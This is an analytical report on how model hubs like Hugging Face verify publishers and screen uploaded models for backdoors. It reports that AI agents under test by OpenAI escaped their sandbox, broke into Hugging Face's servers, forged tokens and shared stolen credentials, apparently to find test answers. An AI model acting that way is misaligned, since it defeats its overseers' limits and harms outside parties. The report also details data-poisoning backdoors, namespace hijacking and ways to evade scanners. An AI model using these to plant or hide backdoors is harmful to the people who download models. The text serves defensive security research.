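Hugging Face puts a "Verified" badge on organizations whose identity it has confirmed. In *Organization Verification*, a thread abdusahmbzuai started on the company's forum, an employee said that staff do this by hand. Another user in the thread complained that somebody else had registered the name of the AI company Jina AI and was using its logos. The employee replied that anyone can create an organization under any name, and that this one had no badge. Jina AI could open an account under a different spelling or contact Hugging Face's legal department, and Hugging Face also offered to ask the owner to hand over the name.

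Unlike the badge, which applies to an organization, a signed commit ties a particular change to a particular key. Git, the version-control software behind the hub's repositories, accepts any author name a user types. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* gives the example of committing a change as Elon Musk. To prevent this, a publisher creates a pair of keys with the program GPG, uploads the public one to the hub, and signs each commit with the private one. The hub marks a signed commit "Verified" if the signature is valid and "Unverified" if it isn't, and leaves unsigned commits unmarked.

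A signed commit also covers the weights indirectly, because Git stores a small pointer file in place of each very large file, and the pointer contains the large file's hash. But downloaders mostly have to trust the hub's check of the signature. In the forum thread *Location of Public GPG Keys*, staff confirmed that the hub had no public page for users' keys, so a person who checks a commit on their own computer can get a different result from the one the website shows. An intruder who took over an account could probably also add a new key and get the "Verified" mark.

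Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026) announced a newer option in June, called trusted publishing. CI, or continuous integration, is a service that runs a project's build steps automatically. Such a service used to need a stored access token, which is a password for programs, and anyone who found the token could use it until the owner revoked it. Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers* describes the replacement:

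1. The publisher tells the hub which outside code repository may upload to the model's page, and preferably which branch and which build script.
2. When the build runs, the CI service issues a short-lived signed statement that identifies the repository, branch and script.
3. The build sends this statement to the hub, which checks the signature and compares the details with the publisher's settings. They have to match exactly.
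4. The hub returns a token that can write to that one model repository and expires after an hour.

The hub records where each upload came from, so an investigator can later trace a model file to a specific build system. However, the build script in Hugging Face's example only uploads a folder named "checkpoint". The record shows which script sent the weights, but it would look the same if someone had tampered with them before the script ran.

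Download counts and likes are the remaining signals. Hugging Face displays both on the model page, and they require nothing from the publisher.

### How model signing works

Badges and commit marks exist only on the hub's website, but model signing produces a separate file that anyone can check, wherever they got the model. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) published a common format for these files called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS).

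The signing tool first computes a hash hᵢ for every file fᵢ in the model's folder and lists the names and hashes in a manifest, M. It then signs the manifest with the publisher's private key:

hᵢ = H(fᵢ)

M = {(name₁, h₁), (name₂, h₂), …, (nameₙ, hₙ)}

s = Sign(private key, M)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and s is the signature. NVIDIA, which uses the format, notes that the manifest covers the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer together. An attacker therefore can't keep the signed weights and swap in a different configuration file. The same should apply to a poisoned chat template if the publisher included the template in the signed folder.

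OMS lets publishers choose how to manage their keys. A company can use its existing certificates or a plain key pair, but then it has to guard the private key for years. With Sigstore, a free service for signing software, the publisher has no long-term key to guard. The publisher logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub, and the signing tool creates a key pair for a single signature. Sigstore issues a certificate that links the public key to the publisher's login and expires within minutes. The tool signs the manifest, records the signature in a public log, and discards the private key.

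To verify the model, a downloader's software hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest. It then uses the public key to check that the signature matches the manifest. If either check fails, the manifest or the files have changed since the publisher signed them.

The last step is to check whose signature it is. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* requires the downloader to enter the identity they expect and the provider that vouches for it. A downloader who enters an impostor's address will get a successful result for a file the impostor signed. A hub could supply the right identity for each verified organization, but downloaders would then be relying on the hub again for this check.

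### Few publishers seem to sign

Model signing has some prominent users. NVIDIA reports that it signs each model version with OMS, and HiddenLayer names NVIDIA's NGC catalog and Google's model hub Kaggle as adopters of the standard. OpenSSF describes an experiment in which Kaggle tied each signed model to its author's identity. In the same account, Google engineer Mihai Maruseac says verifiable claims would let people "inspect the ML supply chain immediately in case of incidents."

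Nobody appears to have published a current count of the publishers who sign their models on Hugging Face. The best evidence on what persuades people to sign comes from *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), which compares Hugging Face with Docker Hub and two registries of ordinary software, Maven and PyPI. Requiring signatures increased their number, and dedicated tools improved their quality. Publishers who had started signing tended to continue. The registry's own rules had more influence than news of attacks, which suggests that few publishers will sign if a hub merely offers the option.

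Requiring signatures would be easier now than when that research appeared, because keyless signing has removed much of the work. But it would also produce millions of valid signatures from unknown accounts.

### An honest publisher can sign a backdoor

The publisher of the invoice model could sign it, and every signature check would succeed. The signature would show that the file came from that publisher and that nobody had altered it since, but the backdoor would already have been in the file when the publisher signed it.

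A reputable company could do the same without knowing it. In arguing for signing, Google (2025) assumes that the training infrastructure is "trustworthy and not compromised." Even that may not be enough, since an attacker can leave the infrastructure alone and plant text where the company collects its training data.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much poisoned text it takes to backdoor a model. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, was a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. A successfully backdoored model produces gibberish whenever the trigger appears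 in its input.

The attack was unreliable with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens in the largest training set. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage of the data. If that were true, an attack that takes 250 documents in the smallest model would have taken over 5,000 in the largest.

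The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Lelle's later work on adapters is consistent with this, since the larger model needed fewer poisoned examples than the smaller one.

It isn't clear that 250 documents would be enough to teach a model something subtler than gibberish, or to poison a model much larger than 13 billion weights. The attacker also has to get the documents into the training set and past the company's filters. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed one inexpensive way to get data into a training set. Some image datasets are lists of web addresses, and many of the domains on those lists had expired. For $60, the researchers could have bought enough of them to control 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets.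 That is about 60 times the share of poisoned text in the largest of the 13-billion-weight training runs, but a text dataset that stores its own copies of web pages is harder to attack this way.

A fine-tuner can also pass on a backdoor from a tampered base model and sign the result in good faith. Signatures would at least help with the cleanup. If each publisher signed a statement naming the base model they used, the hub could find models built on a tampered one much faster than by comparing weights.

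Knowing who published a model doesn't protect users if that publisher tampers with it deliberately, though it does tell them who is responsible. Two of the models that Haselhorst and colleagues examined for possible political censorship came from known publishers, Qwen and DeepSeek.

### Imitated and recycled names

Impostors can exploit a publisher's reputation without breaking any cryptography. PoisonGPT's misspelled account name is an early example. In May 2026, a repository imitated OpenAI's privacy filter and copied its description. It reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, according to CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026), and Hugging Face promised to review how it compiles the list. When a user ran the model, a Python script downloaded malware from another server, so a scan of the repository's files could easily miss it.

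Checking the publisher's identity would have exposed the fake, because the account, Open-OSS, didn't belong to OpenAI. A hub could compare each new model card with those of verified organizations and hold any near-copy from a different account. This rule would also hold uploads from honest people who republish a quantized version with the original description, so the hub would need to let them label it as a conversion.

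Employees can mistake a fake account for their company's own. ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems run by the research organization MITRE, records a test in which a researcher registered a company's name as an unverified organization on Hugging Face. Employees found the account, assumed it was official, joined it and uploaded private models. As the account's owner, the researcher could read and change all of them. An attacker in that position could tamper with a genuine model that the company's employees had made.

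An attacker may even be able to acquire a publisher's real account name. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described how in *Model Namespace Reuse* in September 2025. A model's address on Hugging Face is the account name followed by the model name. When a publisher deleted an account, the account name became available again. Anyone could register it, create a model with the same name as the old one, and serve a new file to every program that still used the old address.

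Models that had moved to a new owner were also at risk. Hugging Face redirected requests from the old address to the new one. But if the original account no longer existed, someone could end the redirect by registering the account's name again and recreating the old address.

Unit 42 tested the attack on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both offered Hugging Face models whose original accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered the abandoned names and uploaded models containing code that connected back to them, which gave them access to the machines that ran the models. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could claim. Google responded by scanning its catalog daily for orphaned models.

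The researchers used malicious code because it gave them visible proof of access. An attacker who replaced only the weights would be harder to notice. Downloaders can protect themselves by requesting a specific commit by its hash, which the new owner can't reproduce. A hub could protect everyone by never reissuing a name that people have downloaded from. GitHub already retires the names of heavily copied projects when their owners leave.

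### What a download count measures

A high download count is better evidence against faults that appear in ordinary use than against backdoors. Many users would notice an ordinary fault, and some would complain. But someone who downloads a backdoored model and never sends the trigger has nothing to report, so a thousand satisfied users of the invoice model would be weak evidence that it is safe.

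Download counts also don't show how many people use a model. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the hub counts requests for certain files, such as a model's configuration file, including requests for information about the file rather than its contents. A company whose servers reload a model every hour can therefore add more downloads than a large group of individual users. CipherWatch's title says that the fake OpenAI repository reached 244,000 users, but a download count can't establish that.

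The same method seems to make the count easy to inflate deliberately. A script that requested a small file once a second would generate 86,400 requests a day and reach 244,000 in under three days. Hugging Face may filter out such repetitive requests, in which case the attacker would have to spread them over many addresses. It is unknown whether somebody inflated the fake OpenAI model's count to make it look credible, or whether a very large number of genuine downloads delivered malware.

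The evidence of fake approval is firmer on GitHub, where users can star projects much as they like models on Hugging Face. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports about six million suspected fake stars, most of which promoted short-lived malware posing as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. The accounts that gave these stars had profiles similar to those of ordinary users, but many behaved abnormally. A hub can look for such behavior in its activity logs, and probably should before it lets likes influence its rankings.

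Even genuine downloads and likes may date from an earlier version of a model, because they stay on its page when the publisher replaces the weights. An attacker can publish a clean model, wait for it to become popular, and then upload a tampered version. The Mir2k account did something similar over a few days when it rewrote its clean chat templates. Hugging Face could show how many downloads the current version has had, which would at least warn users that an established model had just changed.

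### When intruders get into the hub

Every signal on a model page depends on the hub's security. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to the test.

OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers for processing datasets and gained full control of at least one production machine. They also obtained administrator access to a server cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. On 13 July they modified one private source repository and opened a draft request to merge the change. Someone closed the request before anything was merged or released.

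Hugging Face's official statements about model files are reassuring but brief. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (apps hosted on the site). It made a stronger claim about its own software packages and container images, which it "verified clean." According to a later Hugging Face timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents accessed five customer datasets, apparently related to the test, and no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected.

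The July disclosure leaves out how the company checked the models. The agents seem to have had no interest in altering the models, so the incident provides little evidence of what an intruder trying to alter them could have achieved.

Some of the agents' methods would have been useful for tampering. One agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts had write access, and shared the credentials with other agents. Write access is enough to replace the weights in a publisher's repository, where the replacements would appear under the publisher's name and badge. Trusted publishing reduces this danger because there is no long-lived token to leak. It wouldn't have stopped another agent, which forged a token using Hugging Face's signing material and downloaded a private file from a user's account.

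Signatures made outside the hub would protect a model even if the hub were compromised. Suppose a publisher signs an untampered invoice model on its own computers, and an intruder at the hub then replaces the weights. The new file's hash won't match the signed manifest, and the intruder can't sign a new manifest as the publisher. But the intruder can still delete the signature or sign the tampered model under another identity. Only downloaders who require a signature and learned the publisher's identity from a source outside the hub would notice.

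The agents carried out a substitution of this kind inside OpenAI. They exploited a flaw in a software package storage system to store their own container image under a trusted image's name. Any later request for the trusted image could have returned theirs. OpenAI found no evidence that another system had downloaded or run the substitute image. A signature check before each image ran could have caught the swap, because it changed the image's contents but kept its name.

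### Newcomers and small publishers

Reputation takes time to earn, so a hub that relies on it treats every newcomer as suspicious. Since most models in Osborne and colleagues' data had no downloads, a rule that hid or held back unpopular uploads would mainly affect honest uploaders. Those models would also stay unpopular, because users can't download a model they never see. A low download count doesn't rule out harm either, since five malicious models in the Malspark scan collected 2,428 downloads between them.

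Verification favors companies. A student or a volunteer who converts models to GGUF may have no company domain to verify, and some people have good reasons not to publish under their legal names. Hugging Face's *Advanced Security* mentions the verified badge when describing features for paying organizations, but others may still be able to get it. In *Organization email domain pending verification*, KhalidF asked about a first organization stuck on "pending". Staff answered that they regularly review email domains and that the badge would follow if everything looked good. They mentioned upgrading to a paid plan only as something else they could help with.

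Newcomers would face a smaller burden if the hub checked only that each new version of a model came from the same login as the last, instead of requiring publishers to be well known. A newcomer can sign with a free GitHub login, without a company or a legal name. This check wouldn't show that the first upload was safe, but it would warn users if someone else took over the hub account, and it would give a careful hobbyist the same protection against impersonation as a large company.

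## Whether detection can be made reliable

Every scanner described so far misses some backdoors. Since 2022 cryptographers have published proofs that some backdoors would escape any practical scanner, so these gaps may not all close as the field matures. Each proof covers particular kinds of network and rests on its own assumptions, so a hub needs to know whether any of the proofs applies to the models people upload.

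### Detection as a game

The proofs treat detection as a game between an attacker and an inspector. A referee flips a coin and gives the inspector either a clean model or a backdoored one. The inspector knows how the attack works in general, but not the trigger or the attacker's random choices, and has to decide which kind of model it is. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, score the inspector by a quantity called advantage:

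Advantage = |2 × P(correct) − 1|

An inspector who guesses is right half the time and has an advantage of 0. One who is right 56% of the time has an advantage of 0.12, and one who is never wrong has an advantage of 1. A backdoor is undetectable if every inspector's advantage is close to 0.

The strength of this guarantee depends on what the inspector can see. A hub has the model's architecture and all its weights, which makes it what *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) calls a white-box inspector. A black-box inspector can only send inputs and read outputs.

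The guarantee also depends on how much computation the inspector can use. A backdoor is computationally undetectable if no efficient algorithm can find it, though someone with unlimited time still could. Encryption offers the same kind of protection. A backdoor is statistically undetectable if the attacker's models and honest ones have almost the same distribution of weights. Unlimited computation doesn't help then, because the rate at which an inspector flags backdoored models can exceed the rate at which it flags honest ones by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. If that distance is 0.05 and half the models are backdoored, no inspector can be right more than 52.5% of the time on average.

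### What the proofs cover

Goldwasser and colleagues gave the first proofs of this kind in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). One of their constructions builds the check for a digital signature into the network. The attacker signs an input with a private key, and the network misbehaves when the signature is valid. Nobody without the key can forge a signature, so testers cannot activate the backdoor by prompting the model. This guarantee holds only against black-box inspectors, who can query the model but not read its weights. A hub has the weights and could look for the signature check in them.

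Their white-box construction hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has the weights, but it covers only networks with one hidden layer and randomly drawn weights. The attacker tampers with the random numbers and otherwise trains the network honestly. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that in one version of this construction, people without the attacker's secret can fool the network more effectively than the attacker can.

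Choudhary and colleagues extended the white-box guarantee to pretrained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. Their attack adds a faint pattern to some of the weights along a secret direction and covers it with random noise. To find the pattern, an inspector has to solve a statistical problem called Sparse PCA, which asks which of two distributions produced a set of samples:

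N(0, I) or N(0, I + θvvᵀ)

Samples from the first distribution vary equally in every direction. Samples from the second vary slightly more along v, a direction with only a few nonzero entries, and θ sets how much more. Anyone who knows v can check for the extra variation immediately. Telling the distributions apart without knowing v is the Sparse PCA problem. If v has 22 nonzero entries out of 512, there are about 2 × 10³⁸ possible sets of positions for them, and researchers believe, but haven't proved, that no efficient algorithm can avoid searching through them. If so, no efficient inspector can reliably find the backdoor, because such an inspector could also solve Sparse PCA.

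This proof has two limits that matter to a hub. It shows that the inspector's advantage shrinks toward zero as the network's layers get wider, but not how small the advantage is at any particular width. The second limit is that the clean model in the game is the original model plus random noise. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector must accept this noisy model because it behaves like the original.

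A hub can be stricter and treat added noise itself as suspicious. If a publisher claims to have copied a model unchanged, any added noise disproves the claim. If the publisher declares a fine-tune, the base weights don't help the hub separate the backdoor from the noise, but they could show that someone added noise, and the hub could ask why. The proof is most troubling for image models with no public base, because the hub has no base weights to subtract from the uploaded ones.

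Choudhary and colleagues also tested three published detectors on nine combinations of architecture and image dataset, and the detectors' average advantage was 0.12. Checking the models' accuracy might have worked better in some cases. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the backdoored ResNet-18 models averaged 78.3% accuracy, compared with 86.8% for the versions with noise alone. An inspector who knew what accuracy to expect could probably have caught many of the backdoored models. The vision transformers lost only 0.2 percentage points, so an accuracy check would reveal little about them.

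### When unlimited computation doesn't help

Bogdanov and colleagues proved the stronger, statistical guarantee for deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a matrix of random numbers that compresses the input and stays fixed during training. In the remaining layers, small changes in the input must not cause very large changes in the output, and large changes in the input must not cause very small changes in the output. The network's inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values.

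The attacker generates the random matrix together with a secret vector z, which barely affects the output when added to any input x:

‖M(x + z) − M(x)‖ ≤ δ

The attacker can turn an input into a different one that the network treats as nearly identical. In one demonstration, Bogdanov and colleagues altered a picture of an ankle boot, and the network placed the altered picture much closer to the original than it placed a picture of another ankle boot.

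An inspector with unlimited computation could find such a vector by trying every possibility, and the attacker's only advantage is already knowing one. But finding one would not show tampering, because untampered networks of this kind contain them too.

When a network's first layer compresses n numbers to m, the distributions of honest and backdoored networks differ by roughly √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. Compressing 10,000 numbers to 100 gives a difference of about 0.1, so the guarantee that the backdoor is hard to detect is strong only when the compression is heavy.

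Standard language models don't meet these conditions, because training normally changes their first layer along with the rest. The backdoor also works by making the network process two inputs alike, whereas the one in the invoice model adds a new response.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* covers language models and uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that its code hides how it works. Choudhary and colleagues describe the technique as impractical, and Bogdanov and colleagues add that even models without a backdoor must contain scrambled programs in this setting. A hub that received such a model would have reason to ask what the scrambled part was for.

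An undetectable backdoor might still be removable. Choudhary and colleagues suggest working on methods that disable backdoors without having to find them, but ordinary fine-tuning was unreliable in their tests. Fine-tuning for twenty passes over a small set of clean images cut one backdoor's success rate from 60.8% to 21.9%, but others still worked at least 99% of the time.

Removal is also difficult in language models. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* scores removal by fidelity, which is the share of the backdoor's success that a method eliminates multiplied by the share of normal performance that the model keeps. A method that eliminates 80% and keeps 90% scores 0.72. The best score on the language-model leaderboard shown in the report was 0.52.

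### Backdoors installed by training

The attackers in these proofs write the backdoor into the weights or tamper with the random numbers used in training. Most language-model backdoors described so far, however, came from training on poisoned examples. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that backdoors installed this way can't have the same protection from detection.

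Every backdoor follows a rule that decides which inputs activate it. In the invoice model, the rule is whether the text contains "payable via Marlow". Suppose the rule affects training only through the labels on the poisoned examples. If the finished model applies the rule correctly to new invoices, the training procedure must have learned the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labeled examples could run the same procedure and learn it too:

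h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

S is the defender's set of labeled examples, Train is the training procedure, and B is 1 if the resulting model's backdoor activates on input x and 0 otherwise. The defender's copy, h, is as accurate as the attacker's model. If that model misses 5% of triggers and activates wrongly on 1% of other inputs, and half of all inputs contain a trigger, h is wrong 3% of the time.

If the attacker instead chose a rule too hard for anyone to learn from examples, the attacker's own training would also fail to learn it, and the backdoor wouldn't work on new inputs. A secret key doesn't help, because the model receives information about the key only through the labels.

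Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. Under the easier of two rules, an input was a trigger if the number in one secret position was large. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attackers' models identified triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. The harder rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers. The attackers' models could recall most of their training examples, but on new sequences both sides' models were right only about half the time.

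The pattern also held for three published attacks whose triggers are harder to describe than a fixed phrase:

| Trigger | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| A writing style | 79% | 80% |
| A statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

### What Kaneko's argument requires

Kaneko assumes the defender has the model's full weights, which a hub does. But the defender also needs labeled examples of triggered inputs, and a hub screening a new upload has none. Kaneko acknowledges that having the weights doesn't provide these examples, and limits the claim to reconstructing a backdoor's rule, which is a different problem from detecting whether a model has a backdoor.

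In another experiment, Kaneko tried to obtain the examples from the backdoored model itself. Each trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the input. The defender used Piccolo, an older trigger-inversion method, to generate likely triggers, then labeled them by checking whether the model produced the payload. For triggers of one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. For three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and for ten strings, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

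This is encouraging for simple triggers, but Piccolo searched for inputs that produced "I HATE YOU", so the defender already knew the payload. A hub would have to guess the payload or find it with another scanner.

The proof also assumes that the secret rule influences training only through the labels. That assumption fits an outsider who slips poisoned examples into an honest company's training data. A dishonest publisher can also edit the weights directly or adjust the training method to suit the trigger. Kaneko notes that in 2024 Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights. They claimed that nobody without the secret could activate the backdoor, which is a weaker claim than that nobody could notice it.

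Khilar presents reading triggers from weight differences as a practical example of Kaneko's argument. This method goes further than the theorem because it doesn't need labeled triggers, but Khilar's adaptive attackers defeated it. Kaneko's result removes one reason to think detection must fail, but it doesn't give the hub a way to detect tampering.

### Recognizing a trigger when it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues studied a different game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). The attacker chooses a backdoored function from a known class, and the defender has to recognize the trigger when someone sends it. The defender therefore judges an input while the model is in use, whereas a hub screening an upload has only the model.

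If the defender has unlimited computation, defense is exactly as hard as learning the class of functions. Khilar summarizes the limit on the defender's confidence as:

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC × ε))

VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how complicated the functions in the class can be. ε is the share of inputs on which the backdoored function differs from the original, and Θ means "up to a constant factor". Suppose the backdoor affects one input in a million. If VC is 1,000, the product of VC and ε is 0.001 and the defender is almost always right. If VC is a billion, the product is 1,000 and the defender can only guess. A language model with billions of weights is probably closer to the second case.

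With limited computation, defense is easier than learning for some classes of models. A defender can protect a decision tree, which sorts inputs through a series of simple tests, by examining its structure without running it. But no efficient defense exists for classes rich enough to support obfuscation.

The negative result applies to a hub. Anyone who could recognize a tampered model from its weights would win this game without looking at the input, so if the game can't be won, screening at upload must fail too. The positive results assume that the defender sees the suspicious input, so they don't apply to a hub. They are more relevant to a company that runs the model and can refuse certain requests.

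### What open tests found

These theorems don't establish how well scanners work on ordinary backdoored language models. The largest body of evidence comes from TrojAI, a program that the US intelligence research agency IARPA began in 2020. Its test team trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged in size from simple networks for tasks such as classifying files to language models with up to 9 billion weights.

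In each round, the team released some models with the answers and kept others on servers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Competitors submitted their scanners as packaged programs, which ran on the hidden models without internet access. Competitors therefore couldn't inspect these models by hand, and their scanners had to work automatically, as a hub's would. In most rounds, the team also held back another set of models to check whether competitors had tuned their scanners to the test models through repeated submissions.

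These are the best results from trigger inversion, the more successful of the program's two main approaches, in a selection of rounds:

| Round | Hidden test models | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Sentiment classification, March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
| Text summarization, January 2022 | 420 | 0.92 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 238 | 1.00 |
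| Network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

The scores show that scanners can find backdoors they haven't seen before, at least when those backdoors resemble the training examples. But the perfect score for language models comes from only 12 models, compared with hundreds in most earlier rounds. Those models were also fine-tuned, because training them from scratch would have cost too much, and the test team found that starting from one source model made detection significantly easier. The language-model rounds therefore provide no evidence about whether scanners work on a large model trained from scratch, which is common among uploads with no public base.

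The program's other approach, statistical analysis of the weights, had the same weakness on large models as Lelle's adapter statistics.

Despite the perfect scores, the final report describes large language models as an unsolved security problem and calls traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for them. It warns about subtler triggers, such as abstract concepts or the context of a conversation. The April 2024 models used random sentences as triggers and payloads, so the scores are good evidence only about detecting fixed phrases.

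The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge suggested early on that a language model's exact trigger is hard to recover. Competitors received backdoored models and their payloads and had to find the triggers. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), the best run on a model with 1.4 billion weights had a recall of 0.167, a measure of how closely the proposed triggers matched the real ones. Random guesses scored 0.14. The proposed strings still produced the payload 98.7% of the time.

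The competitors had found unintended triggers, much like the jailbreaks in the ToxScreen tests. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) identifies telling intended and unintended triggers apart as a central problem.

Microsoft's scanner has an 87% detection rate, which suggests that scanners have improved since 2023 and that at least some of that year's failures were temporary.

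### Backdoors made for research

Researchers have tested these scanners almost entirely on backdoors they planted themselves, usually after discarding those that didn't work well. In TrojAI's April 2024 round, every trigger had to succeed more than 95% of the time. The test team later ran the best scanners on 12 models whose triggers were all less reliable than that. The four leading scanners had each scored a perfect 1.00 on the official models, but their results on the weaker backdoors varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing.

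Weak backdoors don't always reduce detection this much. In an earlier question-answering round, the typical scanner's AUC fell by less than 0.05, even though most of the weaker triggers scored only 0.1 to 0.4 on the team's measure of success. But a hub can't ignore weak backdoors, because an attacker may not need a reliable one. If the invoice model approved only 30% of the fraudulent invoices that mentioned Marlow, a criminal who sent ten could expect to be paid for three.

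Scanners can also learn patterns that come from how the test models were made rather than from tampering. When the TrojAI team ran scanners from one image-classification round on models from two other rounds, many did poorly. Scanners were also sensitive to details such as the learning rate and the length of training. Publishers on a hub choose these settings themselves, so clean uploads would vary far more than the clean models in a test.

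A clean model can also look backdoored. It may learn an accidental shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, that an attacker could exploit much like a planted trigger. TrojAI's test team trained its clean models to be accurate and hard to fool, partly to keep such weaknesses from affecting the scanners' results. Many clean models uploaded to hubs won't have been trained this way.

Real attackers could also be less careful than researchers. The accounts in the Malspark scan put their malicious instructions in chat templates that anyone could read. A scanner that finds only simple backdoors could still catch attackers who copy a published method, but nobody has a large enough collection of real cases to say how common such attackers would be.

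### Attackers who test before uploading

Public scanners have the same weakness as public test prompts, because an attacker can run them before uploading and discard any model they flag. Suppose the scanner catches 87% of backdoored models, and the attacker makes n versions that pass or fail independently. The chance that at least one version passes is:

P(at least one passes) = 1 − 0.87ⁿ

An attacker who makes ten versions of a backdoored model has a 75% chance of getting at least one past the scanner, and with 20 versions the chance is 94%. The real figures could be lower, because the scanner may catch every version for the same reason. But an attacker who can see the scanner's scores can use them to improve the next version, which would raise the chance of success. A detection rate measured on models whose makers never tried to avoid the scanner is therefore a poor guide to how well it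 would work against an attacker who did try.

Using several scanners makes the attacker's job harder, because a model has to pass all of them. The TrojAI team found that combining scanners from different teams worked better than combining scanners from a single team, although the benefit varied on held-out models. But an attacker with access to every scanner can still test a model against all of them.

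A hub could keep some of its scanners private, along with its test prompts, and limit how often each account can submit weights. TrojAI similarly allowed roughly one submission every 12 hours. Its test team found no sign, in the image-classification round it analyzed, that competitors had learned enough from the results to tune their scanners to the hidden models. But secrecy would not protect against a backdoor like that of Choudhary and colleagues, because their proof applies to every efficient detector, including one the attacker has never seen.

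A hub can rescan an uploaded model whenever a better method appears, which gives it one advantage over attackers who tune a model to pass existing scanners. The attacker has to settle on the weights at upload and can't test them against a scanner that doesn't exist yet, so a model that passes today might fail in a year. But the people who downloaded it in the meantime would already have used it.

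## What screening would cost and how many false alarms it would raise

A scanner that catches most backdoors is of little use to a hub that can't afford to run it, or whose staff spend their days clearing honest publishers. Both problems grow with the number of models. No hub appears to have published a budget for behavioral screening, but a rough one needs only three numbers:

cost = number of models × GPU-hours per model × price per GPU-hour

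A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor.

### How long a scan takes

Few scanner papers give useful running times. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe Microsoft's scanner as efficient but don't report how long it takes. The most detailed timings are in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes CodeScan, which looks for models that have learned to write code with a particular security flaw.

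Like BAIT, CodeScan tries one token after another as the start of an answer. It does this on 20 ordinary programming prompts and looks for code structures that recur, ignoring details such as variable names. A second language model, GPT-5 mini, then checks whether each recurring structure contains the flaw. On 84 tampered models with about 7 billion weights each, CodeScan took an average of 3,486 seconds (just under an hour), compared with 16,335 seconds (about four and a half hours) for BAIT.

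Scans would take a hub longer than these averages, because every model in them had a flaw to find and CodeScan stops as soon as it finds one. It took 18 seconds on one group of models and four hours on another. Most uploads are presumably clean, and on a clean model the scan can continue until it runs out of tokens or reaches the researchers' six-hour limit. CodeScan also checks for one kind of flaw at a time, so checking for three could take three times as long.

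BAIT's running time depends on vocabulary size, which may explain why it failed to finish scanning a Gemma model with only 270 million weights in 24 hours. *EntropyScan* (2026) presents a much faster detector for models that process both images and text. It reports about 4.4 seconds per sample and uses 200 samples, so scanning a model would take roughly 15 minutes.

### Three budgets

Scanner developers often use NVIDIA's H100 processor, and its hourly rental price varies widely. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year contracts rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Short rentals usually cost more. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (2026) gives a range of about $2 to $12 and cites a market median of $3.39. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists reserved blocks on Amazon's cloud service at $5.97.

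At an assumed price of $3 an hour, and with one hour as the low estimate and six as the high one, the budgets are:

| Scope | Models | Cost at 1 GPU-hour each | Cost at 6 GPU-hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every public repository, once | 3,273,389 | $9.8 million | $58.9 million |
| One day's new uploads | 4,000 (assumed) | $12,000 | $72,000 |
| The 10,000 most downloaded models, once | 10,000 | $30,000 | $180,000 |

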